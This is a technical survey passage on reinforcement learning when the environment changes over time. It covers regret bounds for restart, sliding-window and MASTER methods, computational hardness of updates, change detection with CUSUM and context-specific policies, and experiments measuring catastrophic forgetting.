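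With rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A T log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a given MDP this grows roughly as √T.

The proof requires the true MDP to be among the plausible ones, which can stop being true after a changepoint. A driver who has waited at the station 10,000 times has a narrow interval around the old reward, and the new reward may lie far outside it. The simplest remedy is to restart UCRL2 from time to time, discarding all the data. The intervals become wide again, so every action looks promising and the agent tries each one again. Restarting also solves the problem of the driver who stopped visiting the station and never found out that the fares had come back.

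The agent does not know when the changes happen, so it restarts on a schedule. If it restarts every B steps, at most L blocks contain a change, and the agent may lose everything in those, up to LB in total. There are about T/B other blocks, and each costs about √B in learning, which adds T/√B. Long blocks raise the first cost and short blocks raise the second. The two are equal when B = (T/L)^(2/3), and the total is then proportional to L^(1/3)T^(2/3). This calculation needs T in advance. Jaksch and colleagues avoid that by restarting at steps i³/L², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that the blocks gradually get longer. For an environment with L − 1 changes and a diameter that never exceeds D, they prove a bound of

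65 · L^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · D · S · √(A log(T/δ)),

again with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent has to know L, but not the times of the changes.

### One million steps

An agent that knew the changepoints could restart at each one. Its regret would then be about √(T/L) per period and √(LT) over all L periods. The table gives both rates for one million steps, without constants, logarithms or the factors for the size of the MDP.

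| | L = 1 (no change) | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| L^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| √(LT) | 1,000 | about 31,600 |

With L = 1, the agent restarts about a hundred times purely as a precaution against change. Each restart discards good data, and the figure rises tenfold. With L = 1,000, the agent restarts about 10,000 times, or ten times per period on average.

Under both rates, the bound on the average loss per step approaches zero as T grows if the number of changes, L, stays fixed, but not if L grows in proportion to T. If the city changes once every 1,000 steps, L is T/1,000, so L^(1/3)T^(2/3) equals T/10 and √(LT) equals about 0.032T. The bounds on the loss per step therefore stay at 0.1 and about 0.032, however long the taxi operates.

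The constants in these theorems are large. For a small problem with ten states, three actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, the full bound for UCRL2 with restarts is about 460 million after one million steps, even with L = 1. An agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can lose at most one million in that time, and the bound drops below that limit only after about 300 trillion steps. One reason is that the confidence intervals are wide. At step 100,000 of the same problem, the reward interval is ±0.81 for an action tried 100 times and ±0.08 for one tried 10,000 times. The theorem shows how losses grow with the number of changes and the length of the run, but it does not predict how much a real agent would lose.

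### Variation budgets and sliding windows

Counting changes treats a slight increase in traffic and the closure of the station as equal. It also fails when the environment drifts continuously, since every step then begins a new period. A variation budget V instead measures the size of the changes. It adds up, over every step of the run, the largest change in any expected reward and the largest change in any set of transition probabilities. If the reward for waiting falls from 1 to 0, this adds 1 to V, however quickly it happens.

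Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, adapted UCRL2 to this measure. Their algorithm widens the confidence intervals to allow for possible variation since the agent collected its data. With wider intervals alone, regret still grows in proportion to T, so the algorithm also restarts on a schedule tuned to the variation. As in the earlier trade-off, with blocks of B steps, learning adds about T/√B to the regret. Errors from old data add about BV, because the error at each step is at most the variation within the block. The best block length is (T/V)^(2/3), and the regret grows as V^(1/3)T^(2/3). The algorithm needs upper bounds on the variation in rewards and in transitions as inputs.

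A restart discards all earlier data, however recent. A sliding window forgets more gradually. The agent computes its estimates from only the latest W steps, so data from before a changepoint drops out bit by bit and is gone after W steps. Wang Chi Cheung, David Simchi-Levi and Ruihao Zhu analysed this approach in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) and found a difficulty that does not arise in problems with a single state. The data in a window can come from several contexts, and the combined estimate may resemble none of them.

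Suppose that on some days the north road out of a district is open and the south road is blocked, and on other days the reverse is true. The driver can always leave. But if the driver tried each road only on days when it was blocked, the pooled data would show no way out. The estimated MDP would then have an enormous diameter, even though the diameter is small in every real context, and the usual proof would fail. Cheung and colleagues widen the confidence intervals for the transitions even further, so that the plausible set again includes an MDP with a reasonable diameter. This extra optimism worsens their regret bound, which grows as V^(1/4)T^(3/4). One version of their method needs the budget in advance. The other does not, and instead uses a separate learning algorithm to pick the window length for each stretch of time, based on the rewards that earlier choices earned.

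### A method that needs no advance knowledge

Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo (2021) showed in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* how to reach the better rates without knowing L or V. Their method can use any learning algorithm as a black box, provided the algorithm performs well when the environment is nearly stationary and, at each step, outputs an optimistic estimate of the reward it could earn.

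Their method, MASTER, starts many copies of this algorithm at random times and runs them for different durations, with short runs more frequent than long ones. Only one copy acts at any moment, and a newer, shorter run interrupts an older one. The short runs can reveal large changes quickly, while the long runs collect enough data to reveal small ones. MASTER applies two tests. If a copy earns clearly more than the earlier optimistic estimates allowed, the environment must have improved, and if the rewards fall too far below the estimates, it must have got worse. In either case, MASTER discards everything and starts again. It therefore restarts in response to evidence of a change, whereas Jaksch and colleagues restart at times set in advance.

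In most of the settings Wei and Luo consider, the regret grows as the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3). The following table compares these growth rates, again without constants, for one million steps in two imagined environments, one with a few large changes (L = 10, V = 10) and one with many tiny changes (L = 1,000, V = 1).

| Method | Needed in advance | Growth of the bound | Few large changes | Many tiny changes |
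|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 with restarts (Jaksch and colleagues) | L | L^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 21,500 | 100,000 |
| Variation-aware UCRL (Ortner and colleagues) | Limits on the variation | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 21,500 | 10,000 |
| Sliding window (Cheung and colleagues) | V, or nothing in the self-tuning version | V^(1/4)T^(3/4) | 56,200 | 31,600 |
| MASTER (Wei and Luo) | Neither L nor V | Smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 3,200 | 10,000 |

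The sliding window has the worst proven regret bound in one column and the second worst in the other. These are upper bounds, so a sliding window would not necessarily earn less reward in practice.

### Lower bounds

Jaksch and colleagues prove a lower bound on the regret that any algorithm must incur, even in an MDP that never changes. Their construction uses pairs of states, one that pays 0 and one that pays 1. Many actions lead from the first state to the second with the same small probability, and one action has a slightly higher probability. An agent can find that action only by trying the alternatives many times, and most of those tries go to worse actions. For at least ten states and ten actions, a large enough diameter and T ≥ DSA, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) in some MDP of this kind.

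The result extends to a changing environment. If a run has L equal periods, each at least DSA steps long and with a newly hidden better action, nothing from earlier periods helps the agent, even when it knows every changepoint. Its regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT/L) in each period and 0.015√(DSALT) overall. In general, then, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(LT), and if changes keep coming at a constant rate, some regret per step is unavoidable.

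A similar argument applies to variation budgets. With a budget of V = 1 and T = 1,000,000 steps, an opponent can divide the run into 100 periods of 10,000 steps and change the environment by only 0.01 each time. Detecting so small a difference takes about 10,000 tries, by which time the period is over. The agent therefore loses about 0.01 per step, or 10,000 in total, which is V^(1/3)T^(2/3). Weichao Mao and colleagues (2021) made this precise for tasks with episodes of H steps, proving a lower bound proportional to S^(1/3)A^(1/3)V^(1/3)H^(2/3)T^(2/3). They also gave an algorithm whose regret grows in the same way, except with H in place of H^(2/3). This leaves little room for improvement, at least without more knowledge of the changes.

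### When old contexts return

Unlike the taxi's day, the hard cases behind the lower bounds present the agent with something new in every period. Padakandla objects that restarts discard useful knowledge when contexts recur. If the environment alternates between two contexts, UCRL2 with restarts, including the version tuned to the variation, goes back to wide confidence intervals at each restart and has to relearn what it learned before. Even an agent that knows about the alternation needs many steps after each restart to narrow its intervals.

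Relearning from scratch can greatly increase regret when contexts recur. Suppose that T = 1,000,000 steps are divided into L = 1,000 periods that alternate between two contexts. Learning from scratch in every period gives regret of about √(LT), or 31,600. An agent that kept separate data for each context, and always knew which one was in force, would face only two learning problems of 500,000 steps each, with total regret of about 2√500,000, or 1,400. This does not contradict the lower bounds, because the agent uses a regularity that the hard cases lack. Achieving this regret depends on recognising the current context, which algorithms that store old policies have to do from experience.

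### The cost of computing an update

Regret does not measure computing time. An agent may know exactly what has changed and still need a long calculation to find the consequences. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) studies this computing time for an MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. In each round, an adversary picks one action in one state and moves some probability from one possible next state to another. The algorithm only has to keep an approximately correct estimate of the best expected return from the starting state.

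They proved that if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true, the average time per update must, in the worst case, be nearly as large as S × A × H. k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each contain at most k terms. Under SETH, as k grows, no algorithm for k-SAT can be substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments of n variables.

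The proof turns a problem about sets into a changing MDP. Given two collections of n sets, the problem is to decide whether some set C in one collection fits inside some set B in the other or all the overlaps are tiny. Earlier work showed that, under SETH, this takes nearly n² steps. In Papadimitriou and Peng's MDP, each action of a certain type represents a set B and leads to a random element of it. The adversary's updates determine which elements lead to a reward, encoding the sets C one after another. The best expected return is at least H/4 at some point if a C fits inside a B, and at most H/100 throughout if all the overlaps are tiny. An algorithm that needed little computation per update would therefore solve the set problem in fewer steps than is possible under SETH.

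Adding an action, such as a new road for the taxi, is much easier to handle than altering one, such as when an old road becomes jammed with traffic. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose average time per added action grows with H⁵/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, and hardly depends on the number of states. A new action can raise the value of a state but never lower it, so the algorithm can wait to revise an estimate until the value has risen noticeably, and it needs to revise each estimate only a limited number of times.

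In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof, checked in the formal language Lean, that the exponential time hypothesis is false. This hypothesis says that 3-SAT takes exponential time, and SETH implies it, so SETH is also false and no longer supports the hardness result. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, Lance Fortnow describes the new algorithm, which solves k-SAT for any fixed k in time that grows more slowly than any exponential in n. He adds that the failure of the two hypotheses does not make the results derived from them false.

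Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem still follows from SETH, but because SETH has been refuted, the theorem is no longer a reason to think that updates are slow. The refutation does not itself provide a fast update method. The same applies to their result that maintaining a nearly exact value is hard even when the only changes are added actions. Their algorithm for added actions did not use SETH and is unaffected. They had also suggested that an agent might do better to restart from scratch than to update its solution after each change. The refutation removes their computing-time argument for restarting, but the regret bounds for restarts never relied on SETH.

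### Lost reward and retained skill

Regret is also a limited measure of what an agent has learned. It adds up the losses during a run, and Padakandla notes that there is no known way to turn low regret into a policy for controlling the system afterwards.

Retention affects regret only if an old context returns before the run ends. Until then, two agents that have earned the same reward in the same environment have the same regret, even if one has overwritten what it learned in the earlier context and the other has kept it. When the context returns, an agent that has forgotten it but relearns quickly may lose very little. UCRL2 with restarts discards everything it has learned at each restart, yet its regret bound still grows more slowly than T when L is fixed. To measure retention, an experimenter has to return the agent to an earlier context and test its performance before it has time to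 relearn.

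## Detecting a change and keeping a policy for each context

An agent that stores what it learned in each context can avoid restarting and relearning when a context returns, but only if it detects the change and identifies which stored context, if any, now applies.

### Hidden modes

Choi, Yeung and Zhang (2000), in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, formalised this idea as a hidden-mode MDP. A hidden-mode MDP is a family of M contexts, called modes, with N states, K actions and a fixed probability of moving from each mode to each other mode. The agent's actions do not affect mode changes. Their main example is a lift system with morning-rush, evening-rush and quiet modes. The controller cannot observe the mode and has to infer it from where passengers call the lift and get out.

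Rewriting this model as a POMDP, with each mode-state pair as one hidden state, makes it much harder to learn because a general POMDP has M²N²K transition probabilities. The hidden-mode version has only N²MK + M², because the chance of a mode change does not depend on the state or the action.

Choi and colleagues compared the hidden-mode model with a POMDP in a simulation of roadworks, where cars from the left and the right share one lane and a controller chooses which side may go. The problem has 8 states, 2 actions and 3 modes, which gives 393 parameters for the hidden-mode model and 1,152 for the POMDP. In one mode, cars are waiting on the left with probability 0.3 and on the right with probability 0.1. Another mode reverses these figures, and in the third, both are 0.3. The team fitted each model with a version of the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden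 variable at each time step and re-estimating the model from the result. Over 20 runs, the hidden-mode version needed less data to become accurate and ran much faster. It also handled problems with several hundred states and a few modes, on which the POMDP version did not finish in a reasonable time.

Choi and colleagues assumed the number of modes was known, and they learned only the model, not a policy. Padakandla considers the later algorithms for finding policies in hidden-mode MDPs too computationally demanding to be practical.

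### Scoring stored models

RLCD (reinforcement learning with context detection), which Bruno da Silva and colleagues introduced in 2006, does not require the number of contexts to be known in advance.

1. The agent keeps a separate estimate of the transition and reward functions for each context it has identified.
2. After each step, it updates an error score for every stored model, based on how well that model predicts the latest observations.
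3. It treats the model with the lowest error as the active one.
4. If every model's error exceeds a threshold, it creates a new model and makes that one active.

If the threshold is too low, the agent mistakes ordinary bad luck for a new context, and if it is too high, the agent mixes data from different contexts in one model. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) tested RLCD on randomly generated MDPs with a single change, and RLCD created more than four models where two would have been enough. Extra models take up memory and split the data, so each one learns more slowly.

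### A value table for each context

Padakandla and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Context Q-learning, which keeps a separate table of Q estimates for each context and no model of the environment. The agent runs a statistical test on the recent sequence of states and rewards to detect a change in their distribution. When it detects one, it switches to the table for the next context and updates that instead.

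The agent must know the order of the contexts in advance, for example that A and B alternate, but not when the changes happen or what each context's rules are. The method therefore tracks the context by counting changes rather than by recognising the context. In that example, if the test misses one change, the agent will use A's table in B and B's table in A until a second error corrects the mismatch.

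The table gives the mean results of their simulations.

| Test | Measure | Context Q-learning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, one change in 2,000 steps | Reward (higher is better) | 365.6 | 287.4 |
| Random MDPs, two contexts alternating, three changes in 4,000 steps | Reward (higher is better) | 945.9 | 866.9 |
| Sensor that harvests energy, one change in supply | Cost (lower is better) | 498.8 | 675.5 |
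| Traffic signal at one junction, one change in traffic volume | Cost (lower is better) | 1,100 | 1,400 |

In the first test, RLCD earned 91.3 and UCRL2 with restarts earned 176.8. No old context returned in that test, so Context Q-learning's advantage cannot have come from reusing a stored table. Padakandla and colleagues attribute it to starting the new context with a fresh table, whereas the ordinary Q-learner started with estimates biased by the old context. In the second test, where stored tables should help more, the advantage was only 9%, well within one standard deviation. The sensor test is better evidence of retention. When they evaluated the policies after learning had finished, Context Q-learning could still use its table for the first context, but the Q-learner had a good policy only for the last.

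### A cumulative-sum detector by hand

RLCD's error score is a rule of thumb. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, is better understood. Suppose that a wait at the taxi's station brings a fare with probability 0.8 in the old context and 0.2 in the new one. A failed wait is then four times as likely in the new context as in the old, and a successful wait is four times as likely in the old. After each wait, the detector divides the outcome's probability in the new context by its probability in the old and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running score. Each failure adds log 4 = 1.386, each success subtracts 1.386, and the score never falls below zero. Without this floor, a long run of successes would make the score very negative and delay the alarm after a change.

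With a threshold of 5, three failures in a row bring the score from 0 to 4.16, and a fourth brings it to 5.55 and raises the alarm. Failures need not be consecutive. After five failures and one success, for instance, the score is also 5.55, provided it did not hit the floor on the way. After a real change, the score rises on average by

0.8 × 1.386 − 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.83 per wait,

so it should take about six waits to reach 5. Before the change, the average movement is −0.83, which keeps the score near zero, but an unlucky run can still raise a false alarm.

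The exact averages are easy to compute because the score moves up and down in steps of 1.386. The table assumes that the score starts at zero.

| Threshold | Failures in a row needed for an alarm | Average delay after a real change | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 waits | 30 waits |
| 5 | 4 | 6.1 waits | 560 waits |
| 8 | 6 | 9.4 waits | 9,090 waits |
| 10 | 8 | 12.8 waits | 145,620 waits |

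Each increase in the threshold adds less than two steps to the detection delay and makes false alarms about four times rarer. A high threshold therefore works well if contexts last for thousands of steps, because the delay is a small fraction of each context. If contexts last only 20 steps, a delay of 12.8 steps means that most of each context has passed before the change is detected.

In an MDP, the detector uses the probability of each observed transition under the two contexts instead of the probability of a fare. The average rise per step after a change is the KL divergence between the new and old distributions, a measure of how far apart they are. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) notes that when the limit on false alarms is strict, the detection delay is roughly the threshold divided by this average rise,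 and no other test has a much shorter worst-case delay.

This result requires the agent to know both contexts. If it doesn't know the new one, it can compare the old context with the best-fitting alternative that is sufficiently different. Emmanuel Hadoux and colleagues added cumulative sums to RLCD in 2014, using estimated models. When Padakandla and colleagues tried that version, it also created too many models.

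### Changes that are hard to detect

A gradual change is harder to detect. Suppose the chance of a fare has drifted from 0.8 to 0.6. The driver is losing a quarter of the fares, but successes still outnumber failures, so the score falls on average. If the chance stayed at 0.6, an alarm would take about 41 waits with a threshold of 5 and about 330 with a threshold of 10. The alarm would also be misleading, because the driver would respond by adopting the policy for a station where only one wait in five succeeds.

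A change may also affect something the agent does not currently use. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. For example, a robot's joint may weaken during a task that hardly moves it, which matters only when a later task needs the joint. The current policy produces exactly the same distribution of observations with and without a dormant change, so the agent cannot detect it from any amount of passive data. In Nguyen and Huynh's method, the agent sends test pulses to individual parts before it knows the next task, choosing each pulse by how much it should reduce the expected loss relative to its cost. The agent then estimates how much strength remains and, for each possible task, either adjusts its policy or falls back on a safe one. The method assumes that at most one part has changed.

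Two contexts can also look alike under the current policy even though a different policy would do better in one of them. If the driver has stopped going to the station by the time the fares come back, the cumulative-sum score stays at zero, because every observation is equally likely in both contexts. For this reason, Padakandla and colleagues had their agents take a random action 10% of the time. If the driver tries the station on one trip in ten, each visit gives the detector in the example above as much evidence as before, but the average delay at a threshold of 5 rises from 6 trips to 61.

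### Exploring in order to tell contexts apart

Random exploration is inefficient because many of the actions reveal nothing about the context. Banerjee and colleagues proposed choosing informative actions, but only when there is some reason to suspect that the context has changed. Their switching strategy assumes that the agent knows the old and new contexts and the best policy for each. It uses a lower threshold B and an upper threshold A.

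- While the detection score is at most B, the agent follows the best policy for the old context.
- While the score is between B and A, it takes whichever action best distinguishes the contexts, meaning the one with the largest KL divergence between their predictions. If the score falls back to B or below, it returns to the old policy.
- Once the score exceeds A, it switches to the best policy for the new context.

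The strategy was tested on a simulated warehouse that holds up to 20 units. The pattern of customer demand changes at a random time, after about 100 steps on average. The detector gained 2.56 units of information per step under the best policy for the old demand, compared with 8.45 under the most informative policy. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost was 4,057 for a controller that knew the changepoint, 4,980 for ordinary detection with one threshold, and 4,579 for two-threshold switching. Switching therefore removed a little over 40% of the extra cost of not knowing the changepoint. In a warehouse of 10 units, the old policy was already fairly informative, at 1.17 units of information per step compared with 1.72 for the most informative policy. Switching saved less there, reducing the average cost from 2,619 to 2,515.

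Banerjee and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the lowest cost, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment could not do. Padakandla and colleagues showed that detection depends heavily on this choice. In random MDPs with five states and five actions, their detector caught every change with thresholds of 50 and 100, but only 5% of its alarms were correct. With 50,000 and 100,000, every alarm was correct, but it caught only 20% of changes. The best compromise was 500 and 1,000, which caught 80% of changes with 71% of alarms correct, but the same values failed completely with eight states and eight actions. *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that any fixed threshold is ideal. In its model of a single change, the best threshold for switching depends on the system's state.

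Padakandla raises a further objection, which concerns the score that Banerjee and colleagues used when they had no prior estimate of when the change would happen:

SR_{t+1} = (1 + SR_t) × (probability of the transition in the new context / probability in the old).

If the contexts look alike under the current policy, the ratio is 1 and the score grows by 1 at every step, so it will eventually cross any threshold whether or not anything has changed. This is a serious fault in a detector with one threshold. With two thresholds, the score crosses B first and the agent begins to probe, which will usually bring the score back down if the old context still holds. The agent makes some unnecessary probes, but it may also find changes that its normal policy would never reveal.

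### Predicting the next context

A detector reacts only after a change has affected the data. If contexts follow a pattern, an agent can prepare for the next one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Continual Structured Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2021) describes the context with a hidden variable z. This variable is a short list of numbers that stays fixed within an episode and changes between episodes according to p(z′ | z). Unlike a mode, z can vary continuously, as the weight of a robot's load does.

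Their algorithm, LILAC, uses stored episodes to learn z and how it changes. One network estimates z from a finished episode. A second network learns to predict that episode's transitions and rewards from z, which forces z to carry information about the context. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, predicts the next z from the earlier ones. The policy receives the predicted z along with the state, so a single network can behave differently in each context.

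The preprint *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) tested LILAC on four simulated problems: a robot arm reaching for an invisible target that moves between episodes, a running robot with changing wind and target speed, a four-legged robot with a changing load, and an agent collecting food in an open world while unknown forces push it. LILAC earned higher and steadier rewards on all four than soft actor-critic (SAC), the off-policy algorithm it extends. It also beat PPO and SLAC, which infers hidden variables within an episode but does not model how they change between episodes. Each result came from three runs.

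The arm task shows why prediction helps. The target moves around a circle of radius 0.1, by 0.5 radians per episode. An agent that learns one average behaviour does best by reaching for the centre, which is always 0.1 from the target. An agent that reaches for the previous target misses by about 0.05, or by about 0.08 if the target moves 0.8 radians per episode. An agent that has learned the rotation can reach the target exactly. Xie and colleagues varied the movement from 0.2 to 0.8 radians and found that LILAC's performance hardly depended on the speed. LILAC did somewhat better with a fixed target, where it matched SAC, and they attribute its lower performance with moving targets to imprecise predictions.

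All of this depends on changes following a learnable pattern and occurring only between episodes. LILAC also keeps its predicted z for the whole episode, so it does not correct a wrong prediction until the next episode.

### Tests without supplied boundaries

Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents could detect changes without a signal from the experimenter. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) applied a cumulative-sum test to an agent that learns a neural-network model of its environment. The agent's prediction error changes while it is still learning, so Yang standardised each error reading against the previous 100 or so. The detector subtracts 0.5 from each standardised reading, adds the result to a running score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 8. With a reading every 100 frames, an error that stayed three standard deviations above normal would trigger the alarm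 after about 400 frames.

When Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walking robot, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames later in all three runs, with no false alarms beforehand. The runs branched from one trained agent, so they are less independent than runs from three separately trained agents. The detector's moving baseline makes it insensitive to slow drift in the environment, a problem Yang leaves to future work.

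The agent responded to the alarm by discarding most of its replay buffer, and between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change it earned about 200 more per episode than an agent that kept everything. When gravity increased less, to 1.5 times normal, the agent that kept its data did better. It recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded data reached about 716. An agent that detects a change must therefore still decide how much old data to discard. Yang's agent kept no separate policy for normal gravity, and gravity never returned to normal.

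Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, tested recall as well as detection. Their agent evolves small neural networks by mutation and selection, and stores frozen copies of the successful ones under the context where they worked. Each context has a simple linear model of its physics. After an alarm, the agent collects 50 more transitions and checks whether the current model still fits them. If not, it looks for a stored model that does, and creates a new context if none fits well enough.

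The agent was trained to balance a pole on a cart under three combinations of gravity and pole, one after another, and then tested with learning switched off on those three and two new combinations. Over 30 runs, it succeeded in an average of 83.2% of test episodes. It learned more slowly than PPO and was not compared with other methods that store a policy for each context.

The same detector failed on a simulated running robot, reporting many more changes and contexts than there were, even when the robot used one fixed gait throughout. Vicco Zarate and Vicco did not isolate the cause, but suggest that a linear model may fit the physics of a running body badly. They replaced the detector with a fixed sequence of 64 test movements after every episode, so the response does not depend on the current policy. This lengthens each episode by 6.4% and requires resetting the robot each time, which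 is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

### The memory cost of one policy per context

The memory these methods need grows with the number of distinct contexts, not with the number of changes. If contexts A and B alternate a thousand times, Context Q-learning still stores only two tables. For the traffic junction in Padakandla and colleagues' simulation, with 324 states and 11 possible green times, each table has 3,564 entries. RLCD would need a full table of transition probabilities, with about 1.15 million entries per context.

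These amounts are small for a modern computer, but they grow when a detector creates contexts that do not exist, and a quantity that varies continuously does not divide into a definite number of contexts. Padakandla considers one table per context unscalable for this reason. LILAC avoids this growth because each new context adds only another value of z. However, it trains one shared network from a replay buffer of past episodes, and Xie and colleagues assume that storing those episodes is practical.

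## Task-sequence experiments that measure forgetting

Using a single network for all contexts avoids storing a separate policy for each one, but training it on one context can worsen its performance on contexts it learned earlier. Most experiments on this problem train an agent on a series of tasks and keep retesting it on the earlier ones.

### How training for one context damages another

Suppose the taxi agent predicts the reward for waiting at the station by adding two weights, a station weight that always counts and a morning weight that counts only in the morning. The reward is 1 in the morning and 0 at midday, so the correct weights are 0 for the station and 1 for the morning. Each update changes all the weights in use by the same amount, in the direction that reduces the current error.

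Both weights start at 0. During the first morning they rise together to 0.5, which gives the correct prediction of 1. At midday only the station weight is in use, and it falls to 0, the correct midday prediction. But this lowers the morning prediction to 0.5, half of what the agent had learned, although the agent observes the time of day and has enough weights to predict both periods correctly. The midday error does not depend on the morning prediction, so the midday updates do nothing to preserve it.

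Repetition gradually reverses the forgetting. The morning prediction is 0.75 at the end of the second day and 0.875 at the end of the third. An agent that practised on a mixture of morning and midday examples would approach the same solution without long runs of updates favouring one or the other. A deep network has far more weights, but the same thing happens wherever two contexts share them.

Khetarpal and colleagues blame forgetting on the episodic objective, which doesn't protect old skills because it leaves out the reward from later episodes. They find the same bias in supervised learning, where the standard training method treats the current data as representative of all future data.

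Extending the objective beyond the episode would not be enough by itself, because discounting also makes distant rewards count for little. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. Giving a reward 100,000 steps away a weight of 0.37 would require a γ of about 0.99999. With an ordinary discount factor, retaining a skill that the agent will not need for a long time therefore adds little to the objective.

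### Training in sequence and testing on every task

In the standard experiment, an agent trains on task 1 for a fixed number of steps, then on task 2, and so on. At intervals the experimenter tests it on all the tasks. Let R_{j,i} be the agent's performance on task i after it has trained on task j, let T be the number of tasks, and let b_i be the performance of an untrained agent on task i. Backward and forward transfer are then

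BWT = [1/(T − 1)] Σ (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i}), summed over i = 1, …, T − 1,

FWT = [1/(T − 1)] Σ (R_{i−1,i} − b_i), summed over i = 2, …, T.

The following table gives invented success rates for three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After task 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| After task 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| After task 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

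By the end, the agent's score has fallen by 0.70 on task 1 and 0.30 on task 2, so BWT is −0.50. Just before starting each of tasks 2 and 3, the agent scored 0.20 higher on that task than an untrained agent, so FWT is 0.20.

A backward transfer (BWT) of zero can mean that an agent retained what it learned or that it never learned anything. For example, an agent that scores 0.10 on every task from start to finish has a BWT of zero. BWT therefore needs to be reported alongside the task scores.

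Forward transfer has a second common definition, based on learning speed. If AUC_i is the agent's average success rate while it trains on task i, and AUC_i^b is the average for an agent that learns the task from scratch, then

FT_i = (AUC_i − AUC_i^b) / (1 − AUC_i^b).

An average of 0.6 instead of 0.5 gives an FT of 0.2. Pan and colleagues warn that FT and FWT are not interchangeable. An agent may start a new task with no ability, which gives an FWT of zero, and still learn it faster than one trained from scratch.

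Tests at the end of each task can also miss changes in performance during the task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when a new one begins and then partly recovers. The paper also points out that a low score on an old task can have causes other than forgetting. If the same observation calls for different actions under different goals, an agent may still have the right policy but be unable to tell which goal applies.

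### Four ways to park a car

Nolle and colleagues asked whether some types of algorithm forget less than others without any added mechanism to prevent forgetting. Their agents learned to park a simulated car in four kinds of bay that differed only in angle: perpendicular, diagonal at 25 degrees, diagonal at 50 degrees, and parallel. An episode ended when the car parked, crashed or ran out of time.

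Nolle and colleagues compared PPO, which is on-policy, with SAC, which is off-policy, and Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent inside it. They chose the reward function and the algorithms' settings using only perpendicular parking, as if they did not know the later tasks. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps on each task, in the order above. The results are averages over five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama.

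PPO and Drama lost most of their perpendicular parking ability soon after the switch to the 25-degree bays. PPO's backward transfer over the whole sequence was −0.904, meaning its success rate on the three earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points. Its forward transfer was 0.058. Drama's model did not reduce its forgetting. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the model may apply to every kind of bay, but that the policy trained inside it is still specific to the current kind.

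SAC kept its success rate at perpendicular parking until about step 1.25 million, well into the third task. Its replay buffer held one million items. At step 1 million, half of these came from perpendicular parking and half from the 25-degree bays, so SAC had been training on both tasks at once. From then on, new data replaced the oldest. Data from perpendicular parking made up a quarter of the buffer by step 1.25 million and was gone by step 1.5 million.

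Limited network capacity does not explain the forgetting. When Nolle and colleagues picked one of the four tasks at random for each episode, over two million steps in total, all three agents reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on a single task, so the networks could represent all four policies at once. Such training requires access to every task from the beginning, which an agent in a changing environment does not have.

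The timing of SAC's decline fits the buffer explanation well, but Nolle and colleagues did not vary the buffer's size, and SAC differs from PPO in other ways too.

### Old data in Continual World

An older benchmark provides a partial check, showing that an off-policy algorithm such as SAC gives little protection against forgetting once its old data is gone. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) gave a simulated robot arm ten tasks, such as hammering a nail and closing a tap, and then the same ten again, with a million steps for each. The basic agent used SAC but emptied its buffer at every change of task. Its success rate on a task fell by an average of 0.73 between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence. Its final average over all twenty tasks was 0.05, which is what an agent would score if it could do only the last one.

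Keeping all the data does not guarantee success either. A version that never emptied its buffer showed little forgetting (0.07), but its final average success rate was only 0.12 because it had learned so little. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the old data constrained the critic, the part of SAC that estimates action values, too much. A buffer that covers two similar parking tasks is evidently much easier to learn from than one that covers up to ten varied tasks.

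The benchmark also showed that measuring forgetting alone is misleading. A simple penalty on changes to the weights reduced forgetting to 0.02, but forward transfer, measured as learning speed, fell to −0.71, compared with 0.20 for the basic agent. PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, was the most successful of the seven methods tested. It ended with an average success rate of 0.80 and almost no forgetting, but it learned new tasks no faster than the basic agent.

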